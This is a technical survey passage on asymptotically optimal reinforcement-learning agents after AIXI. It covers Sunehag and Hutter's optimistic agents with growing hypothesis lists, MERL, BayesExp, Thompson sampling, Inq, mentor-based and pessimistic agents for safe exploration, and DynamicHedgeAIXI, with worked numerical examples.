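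The agent may still add many environments during a period with few disagreements, and these can later push the number of disagreements over the budget for a while. For the last part of the theorem, Sunehag and Hutter therefore add a cap: a new environment must also wait if more than N(t) have already entered. Since each disagreement eliminates an environment, the number of disagreements then stays within N(t). If N(t)/t tends to zero, so does the agent's error rate, and the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal. AIXI is not weakly asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter's agent is, but it relies on scheduled exploration, which this agent doesn't need.

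When γ is above 0, a new environment can change the agent's plan before it has produced the expected reward. Each environment added after the true one can therefore cause errors both before it is added and afterwards, until it is refuted. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, each such environment causes at most about 92 errors.

### How fast to add hypotheses

The designer chooses N(t), which involves a trade-off. Suppose the true environment is 20th in the enumeration. With N(t) = √t, it enters the class at about step 400. With N(t) = log₂ t, it enters at about step 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. In the worst case, the agent makes an error at every step until then.

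| Steps taken | Most errors with N(t) = √t | Most errors with N(t) = log₂ t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 1,400 | 1 million |
| 1 billion | about 32,000 | about 1.05 million |
| 10 trillion | about 3.2 million | about 1.05 million |

After the true environment has entered the class, the slower budget admits only one more environment each time the agent's age doubles, so hardly any errors follow. But the true environment takes so long to enter that this budget's bound becomes the better one only after about 1.1 trillion steps. An agent that knew it had found the true environment could stop adding hypotheses, but it usually can't know this, because an environment it hasn't yet considered might fit the history equally well and offer more reward.

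Twentieth place is also very favourable. In an enumeration of programs by length, a program of 50 bits could be around the 10¹⁵th. The agent adds at most one environment per step, so it would wait about 10¹⁵ steps even with the fastest budget, and about 10³⁰ with √t. The theorem shows that an agent can start with a few hypotheses and still learn to act well in any environment of an infinite class. Whether it does so within a useful time depends almost entirely on the order in which hypotheses arrive, which the designer has to choose. No program could even enumerate the class of all deterministic computable environments, because of the same stuck programs that prevent a computer from running AIXI.

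### Environments that involve chance

Deterministic hypotheses are easy to refute, but the hypothesis that a machine pays out half the time is compatible with any sequence of results, however unlikely. For finite lists, Sunehag and Hutter solved this problem in 2012 by comparing likelihoods. At each step, the agent calculates the probability of everything observed so far under each hypothesis. It deletes a hypothesis if this probability falls below a fraction z of the highest one on the list.

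Suppose the machine really pays out 80% of the time and z is 0.01. The hypothesis that it pays out 50% of the time typically falls below the threshold after about 24 plays. The true environment can also fall below it through bad luck, but the chance of this ever happening is at most z times the number of other environments, or 9% for a list of ten. Reducing z to 0.001 lowers that limit to 0.9% but lengthens the typical wait to about 36 plays.

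If the true environment is never excluded, the agent's performance eventually stays within any chosen ε of the optimum. Each false environment is either excluded or comes to make the same predictions as the true one along the agent's path. The remaining environments then predict the same return for the agent's policy, and the argument from the deterministic case applies again. Unlike in that case, the agent must reconsider its choice at every step, because a hypothesis can stop being the most optimistic while remaining on the list.

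This theorem doesn't bound the number of errors. To get a bound, Sunehag and Hutter borrowed a different test from MERL, an agent that Hutter, Sunehag and Tor Lattimore published in 2013. When the highest and lowest values that the environments predict for the chosen action differ by more than ε/4, at least one of those two predictions must be substantially wrong. The agent keeps a running total of how far each environment's predictions are off, and deletes an environment when its total is larger than chance would explain. The number of errors then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list divided by ε², so halving ε quadruples it. Sunehag and Hutter proved this for γ = 0 and conjectured it for higher values.

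The same methods can handle some infinite classes. If the machine's chance of paying out could be anything from 0 to 1, a list of 50 evenly spaced values contains one within 0.01 of the truth, close enough to estimate the value to within 0.1 when γ = 0.9. But the list grows quickly with the number of unknowns. Ten unknown probabilities would need 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, combinations.

For growing lists of environments that involve chance, Theorem 46 requires every environment in the class to give positive probability to anything that could really happen, as AIXI's mixture does on any reference machine. The predictions of all the listed environments then converge to the truth along the agent's path, so the agent doesn't need to delete any of them. The theorem also assumes that after any history, some environment in the class predicts at least as much reward as the agent could really obtain. The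 proof needs the slightly stronger assumption that, from some time on, such an environment is on the agent's current list at every step. As before, the number of errors is at most the number of disagreements plus a constant, and every environment eventually enters the list.

This time, however, the average error rate need not tend to zero. In the deterministic case each disagreement eliminates an environment, but in the stochastic case a new environment may disagree with the others for arbitrarily long before their predictions converge. Suppose N(t) = √t and the agent has counted 900 disagreements by step 1,000,000. The budget is 1,000, so the agent adds a new environment, which causes nine million steps of disagreement. By step 10 million, 90% of all steps have been disagreements, and any of them may have been errors. The agent then cannot add another environment for about 80 trillion steps,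 during which that share falls almost to zero, but the next addition may cause an even longer disagreement.

For future work, Sunehag and Hutter suggested lowering ε with each added environment and deleting an environment after a fixed number of disagreements, which would limit the harm from each addition. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, later achieved an even stronger goal for all computable environments with a different agent. Their agent explores at random, so the argument about "up" and "down" doesn't apply to it.

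### Heaven and hell

Under all of these results, as under the two asymptotic standards, falling into a trap counts little against an agent. In an extreme example from Hutter's 2005 book, the agent has two actions. One leads to heaven, where every reward is the highest possible, and the other to hell, where every reward is the lowest, and the agent cannot tell which is which. Whatever rule it uses, there is a world in which that rule sends it to hell. It then counts as having made one error and as acting optimally forever after.

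Sunehag and Hutter concluded that no agent can guarantee good outcomes in general reinforcement learning. They added that an agent able to destroy itself could achieve a very low error count by doing so. They therefore wanted their agents to satisfy axioms of rationality as well as error bounds. The axioms rule out an agent that destroys itself to reduce its error count, but they don't stop an optimistic agent from taking large risks. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.9 at every step forever, while another gives 1 at every step in one listed environment and 0 in nine others. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the first action is worth 9 and the second is worth 10 in the best case, so the optimist takes the second. If one of the nine environments is the true one, the agent never receives any reward, yet it stays well within its bound of 414 errors.

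The bounds mean more in environments where the agent can always recover its former prospects. For other environments, Sunehag and Hutter suggested first using a pessimistic rule to exclude every action that leads to disaster in at least one listed environment, then letting the optimistic agent choose among the rest. In the example with the ten environments, this rule would leave only the safe 0.9. The rule can also exclude the best action, in which case the bounds would compare the agent only with what the remaining actions can achieve. In the heaven-and-hell example, it would exclude both actions, and the agent would have to reconsider them.

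## Later work, 2013 to 2026: rival guarantees, dangers of optimism and changing model sets

Optimism is one of several ways to make an agent explore more than AIXI does. Other agents explore in separate phases or at random, and some have stronger guarantees than Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agents.

### Exploring in separate phases

Sunehag and Hutter helped design one of the rivals, MERL, which Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) describe in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*. Its test for deleting hypotheses reappears in the 2015 article. MERL starts with a finite list of environments, which may involve chance. Among the policies that are best in at least one remaining environment, it finds the one with the largest gap between its highest and lowest predicted values. If the gap is too large, MERL follows that policy for a fixed number of steps (67 when γ = 0.9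 and ε = 0.1) and compares the return with the predictions. Otherwise it follows the best policy for the first environment left on the list, which is good enough because the remaining environments give similar predictions.

If the true environment is on the list, then with high probability the number of ε-errors is at most of the order of

N / (ε²(1 − γ)³)

where N is the length of the list, multiplied by some logarithmic factors. The bound holds for every γ below 1, whereas Sunehag and Hutter proved their similar bound for optimistic agents only for γ = 0. Lattimore and colleagues also showed that for some lists no agent can do better, apart from the logarithmic factors. The constants in the proof are very generous. For ten environments, with γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the full bound is about 4 × 10¹⁵ steps.

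As with the optimistic agent, the bound extends to infinite classes that a finite list can approximate. The class of all computable environments can't be approximated this way, and no agent has a finite error bound for the whole class.

BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter introduced in 2014 and Leike later revised, does cover that class, but with a weaker kind of guarantee: it is weakly asymptotically optimal for all computable environments. As Aslanides, Leike and Hutter explain in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), it acts like AIXI until it expects the most informative plan to gain more than a threshold amount of information about which environment is the true one. It then follows that plan for a while, ignoring reward. Information is measured in bits. Four equally likely environments amount to two bits of uncertainty, and an experiment that rules out two of them gains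 one bit. The threshold falls over time, but if the agent's initial uncertainty is finite, there is only so much to learn, and the bursts of exploration become rarer.

Sunehag and Hutter object that pure exploration wastes effort on options the agent already knows to be poor. This objection applies fully to BayesExp, but less to MERL, which tests only policies that are best in at least one environment. Still, suppose option X gives either 0 or 0.75, and option Y gives either 0.7 or 0.8. MERL tries X first because its value is more uncertain. An optimistic agent tries Y first, and if Y gives 0.8, it never needs to try X.

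### Exploring by chance

Strens's method of drawing one hypothesis and acting on it for a while is a form of Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) applied it to general reinforcement learning in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. Their agent keeps each hypothesis it draws until nearly all of the discounted future has passed. They proved that the agent's expected shortfall tends to zero for any countable class containing the true environment.

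The true environment keeps a positive weight, so the agent keeps drawing it and learns what following the best policy leads to. It also draws false environments that predict higher rewards, but it learns that these predictions are wrong by acting on them. The theorem allows mistakes to continue forever, as long as they become ever less likely. For example, an agent with an independent 1/t chance of a serious mistake at step t would satisfy it, though it would never stop making mistakes. Leike and colleagues also showed that, in environments where the agent can always recover and under mild conditions on discounting, the total reward lost compared with following the best policy from the start grows more slowly than time.

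This agent resembles the one in the 2013 paper because it acts on an explicit theory drawn from a much larger belief. But the proof assumes exact samples from the posterior, which no practical process can produce when the class contains all programs.

Inq, the randomised agent that Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2019, has the strongest guarantee of all. It is strongly asymptotically optimal for all computable environments, including those that involve chance, which no deterministic agent can be. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length, each designed to gain as much information as possible. At each step, the probability of taking the action that a particular m-step expedition prescribes is

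the smaller of 1 / (m²(m + 1)) and η × expected information gain

where η is a constant. Inq doesn't commit itself to finishing an expedition, so it has to choose the same one m times in a row. For a given five-step expedition, the chance is at most 1/150 at each step, so Inq completes it at most about once in 76 billion attempts. This is enough for a result about the infinite future.

The proof assumes that Inq doesn't plan ever further ahead and that its initial uncertainty is finite. Inq can therefore gain only a finite amount of information, so exploring must eventually stop being informative. As a result, its predictions about every course of action become accurate, and it can choose the best one. Like every agent with this guarantee, Inq is uncomputable.

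| Agent | Class of environments | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| MERL | A finite list | A limited number of errors, with high probability |
| BayesExp | All computable environments | The average shortfall tends to zero |
| Thompson sampling | Any countable class | The expected shortfall tends to zero |
| Inq | Any countable class | The shortfall tends to zero with probability 1 |
| Optimist with a growing list | An infinite list of deterministic environments | The average shortfall tends to zero, proved for γ = 0 |

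The optimistic agent ranks below BayesExp and Inq in this comparison, but it needs only a finite set of hypotheses at any one time and no weights.

### Experiments without an optimist

Aslanides's master's thesis, *AIXIJS* (2016), presents software for comparing agents of this kind in small simulated worlds, and the 2017 survey reports further experiments with the software. Both list optimism among the proposed repairs to AIXI, but neither includes an experiment with an optimistic agent.

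In the main test, an agent searched a maze of 10 × 10 tiles for a dispenser that gave a reward of 100 on 75% of the steps the agent spent there. Each step onto an empty tile carried a penalty of 1. The agents could plan only six steps ahead. An approximation of AIXI did better than Thompson sampling, although Thompson sampling has the better guarantee. When the Thompson agent drew a hypothesis that placed the dispenser more than six steps away, it found no benefit in any action and moved at random. When the hypothesis placed the dispenser nearby, the agent went to that tile and waited, even after one or two visits had made that location unlikely. The gap narrowed when Aslanides and colleagues gave both agents a horizon of ten steps and equal computing time, since planning with one hypothesis takes less computation than planning with all of them.

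They also tested an agent that acts on the simplest hypothesis it hasn't yet refuted. In a maze where the dispenser always gave a reward, this agent clearly beat the AIXI approximation, which started with equal weights on all tiles. The hypotheses were ordered by the dispenser's position, so the agent searched the tiles near its starting point systematically. It failed in a maze where the dispenser gave rewards at random, presumably because a few missed rewards never strictly refute a hypothesis. An optimistic agent would probably have searched nearby tiles first without any special ordering, because the hypothesis with the nearest dispenser predicts the earliest reward.

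### Why exploring everything is dangerous

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) argue that asymptotic optimality is a dangerous goal. They prove that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for all computable environments, then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. An event remains accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which the agent could follow a certain policy for a fixed number of steps and cause the event with at least a fixed probability. The result is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, because an event then counts as accessible only if the situation recurs in a lasting share of all steps.

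The most important event is the agent's own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if its destruction becomes inaccessible, because a person or an autopilot that could no longer harm itself would also have lost most of its other abilities.

The theorems assume that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning a course of action whose value approaches the maximum. The proof resembles the earlier argument about "up" and "down". Suppose the agent has tried a dangerous action 50 times and stops. Some computable environment is identical to the true one so far but gives the highest reward forever after the 51st try. The agent must eventually do well in that environment too, so it has to try again to rule it out. The same reasoning applies to the 52nd try. If each try has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 is about 0.7%.

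This makes AIXI's reluctance to explore look more reasonable. In one of their examples, action 0 always gives a reward of ½, while action 1 gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability ½ to action 1 never giving a reward. With γ = 0.9, and values scaled so that the maximum is 1, trying action 1 once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed try at step 100, trying again is worth at most 0.455, so a Bayesian agent gives up. Giving up may be a mistake, but it could save the agent if trying were dangerous.

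The theorem doesn't apply to Sunehag and Hutter's agent if its list of environments is finite, and neither did the argument about "up" and "down". It does apply if the list grows to eventually include a separate environment for every number of tries. Each of these environments predicts the highest possible reward when it enters the list, so the optimistic rule would send the agent back to the dangerous action.

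None of this matters where every mistake is reversible, as many researchers assume. Cohen and colleagues think this assumption may have misled the field about safe exploration. Their solution is an agent called Mentee, which explores only by deferring to a mentor, who chooses the action. It defers more often when it expects to learn more. They proved that the chance of deferring tends to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. The proof assumes a computable environment, finite initial uncertainty, a bounded horizon and a mentor whose policy is among those Mentee considers possible.

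They tested Mentee in a 10 × 10 grid where each tile had a 20% chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than BayesExp, Thompson sampling, Inq and the mentor, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee explores safely, but it can still walk into a trap while doing what it wrongly believes to be best.

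### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address that remaining danger. They say that Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent directly inspired theirs. It acts on

the π that maximises the lowest value V(π, ν | h) among the environments ν in a set

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent considers the most probable environments, taken in order until their combined weight exceeds a number β. In the example with theories A, B and C, whose weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, an optimist holding all three chooses action y because B predicts 0.9. A pessimist with β = 0.85 considers A and B and values y at 0.4. With β = 0.95 it also considers C and values y at 0.1. In both cases it chooses x, which gives 0.5 whatever happens. Cohen and Hutter returned to the economists' model of caution, which Sunehag and Hutter had reversed to make an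 agent explore.

A pessimistic agent hardly explores, so this one has a mentor too. It uses its current weights to sample one environment and one guess about the mentor's policy. It defers to the mentor if doing so looks better than its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. In the limit, it almost never asks for help and does at least as well as the mentor. It may do better. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of ½, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time.

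The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. The chance that the agent, acting without the mentor, ever causes a given event for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (initial weight of the event's "doom" environment)

The doom environment is identical to the true one until the event happens, after which it gives zero reward forever. Until then, both fit the history equally well, so experience can't make the doom environment less likely relative to the true one. If β is high enough, the doom environment stays in the set, and causing the event looks like the worst thing the agent could do. Cohen and Hutter use imagined zero-reward environments to deter an agent, just as the earlier proof used imagined high-reward ones to attract one. Nobody has to tell the agent which events are bad, but it also avoids harmless new events.

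The theorem assumes that the true environment belongs to a class defined by limits on computing time and memory, that a program can recognise the event within slightly tighter limits, and that the agent's actual rewards never fall below some positive number. The required β can be extremely close to 1. If the doom environment's program is 50 bits long, its weight is about 10⁻¹⁵, and keeping the risk below 1% requires a β within about 10⁻¹⁷ of 1. A long period in which the mentor chooses every action would help, because it could raise the weights of the true environment and its doom version before the agent takes over.

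A high β means that the agent must consider an enormous number of environments, which conflicts with the idea of acting on a few explicit theories. Without the relevant hypothesis, an optimistic agent misses an opportunity, but a pessimistic agent may be unaware of a danger.

### Models that enter and leave

The agents above, apart from the optimist with a growing list, all use a class of environments that their designers fix in advance. Practical approximations of AIXI did the same for many years. Φ-AIXI-CTW, which Samuel Yang-Zhao, Tianyu Wang and Kee Siong Ng presented in 2022, improves on MC-AIXI-CTW by using trees that branch on logical statements about the history, such as "the infection rate is above a certain level". With ten statements, one tree averages over 2¹⁰²⁴ models, and the work per update grows only in proportion to the number of statements. But the agent keeps the statements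 it selects at the start.

Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2024), in *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, let the set of models change while the agent is running. A human operator supplies new models to their agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI. When the agent runs out of room, a new model permanently replaces an old one. The agent updates the models' weights by Bayes' rule, but based only on how well they predict rewards. Because a new model has no record, the agent treats it as if it had so far predicted exactly as well as the whole mixture. In the version they tested, a new model that joins nine others therefore starts with exactly one tenth of the weight, provided no model has ever been removed.

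In DynamicHedgeAIXI, a theory added late gains weight only from later rewards, whereas in the earlier calculation it got credit at once for the old observations it explained. Tailoring a model to old data therefore gains it no weight, but a model that really does explain the past also starts with no more weight than one that doesn't.

The agent chooses the action with the highest average value across its models, as AIXI does, and this rule does not make it optimistic. It calculates the value under each model separately, as though that model were certainly true, so the average leaves out whatever the agent might gain by finding out which model is right.

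Yang-Zhao and colleagues compare the agent's value estimates with those of the best sequence of available models, where the sequence may switch only to a model that has just arrived. They proved that the expected squared differences add up to at most

4 · k · H³ · (highest reward)² · ln(number of models seen)

where k is the number of switches and H is the planning horizon. With k = 5, H = 10, rewards up to 1 and 20 models, the total is about 60,000. Over a million steps, the typical error is then at most about 0.25, on a scale where values can reach about 10. The theorem concerns the accuracy of the estimates, and it assumes that the models in the sequence describe the world correctly. It doesn't guarantee that the agent finds the best policy, and it offers no protection if the operator never supplies a good model.

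In the experiments, a new model replaced the one with the lowest weight every 4,000 steps. To imitate an operator whose advice improves, the researchers built the first models from 5% useful statements and 95% useless ones, then raised the useful share by five percentage points with each replacement. They trained each new model on the previous 4,000 steps. The three tasks were playing rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, driving a taxi on a 2 × 5 grid, and controlling an epidemic in a network of 1,133 people through vaccination and quarantine.

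The results are learning curves averaged over five runs. In the taxi and epidemic tasks, DynamicHedgeAIXI did far better than two methods based on decision trees. It also learned faster than a version in which each new model took the weight of the one it replaced, especially in the taxi task. In rock-paper-scissors, one of the tree methods was steadier, because two statements are enough to describe that game and each new model disturbed DynamicHedgeAIXI's weights. DynamicHedgeAIXI eventually reached optimal play. Between steps 40,000 and 60,000 of one epidemic run, a new model twice took over the highest weight.

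These experiments show that an agent can benefit from replacing its theories, at least when better ones keep arriving. But the agent doesn't generate the theories. Yang-Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this places a heavy burden on the human expert, and suggest automating part of the work by having a program propose statements at regular intervals.

### Uptake of the 2013 paper

Although Hutter is an author of both papers, the 2024 one cites none of his work with Sunehag. For handling new models, it cites studies of how to combine the advice of a changing group of experts. Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, has recorded one citation of the 2013 paper, though its counts are incomplete. Later researchers usually cite the 2015 article instead. Leike and colleagues cite it as one way to achieve asymptotic optimality, Aslanides as a proposed repair to AIXI, and Cohen and Hutter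 as the model for their pessimistic rule. All of them cite it for its treatment of optimism, and none of their agents adds hypotheses to its class as it learns.
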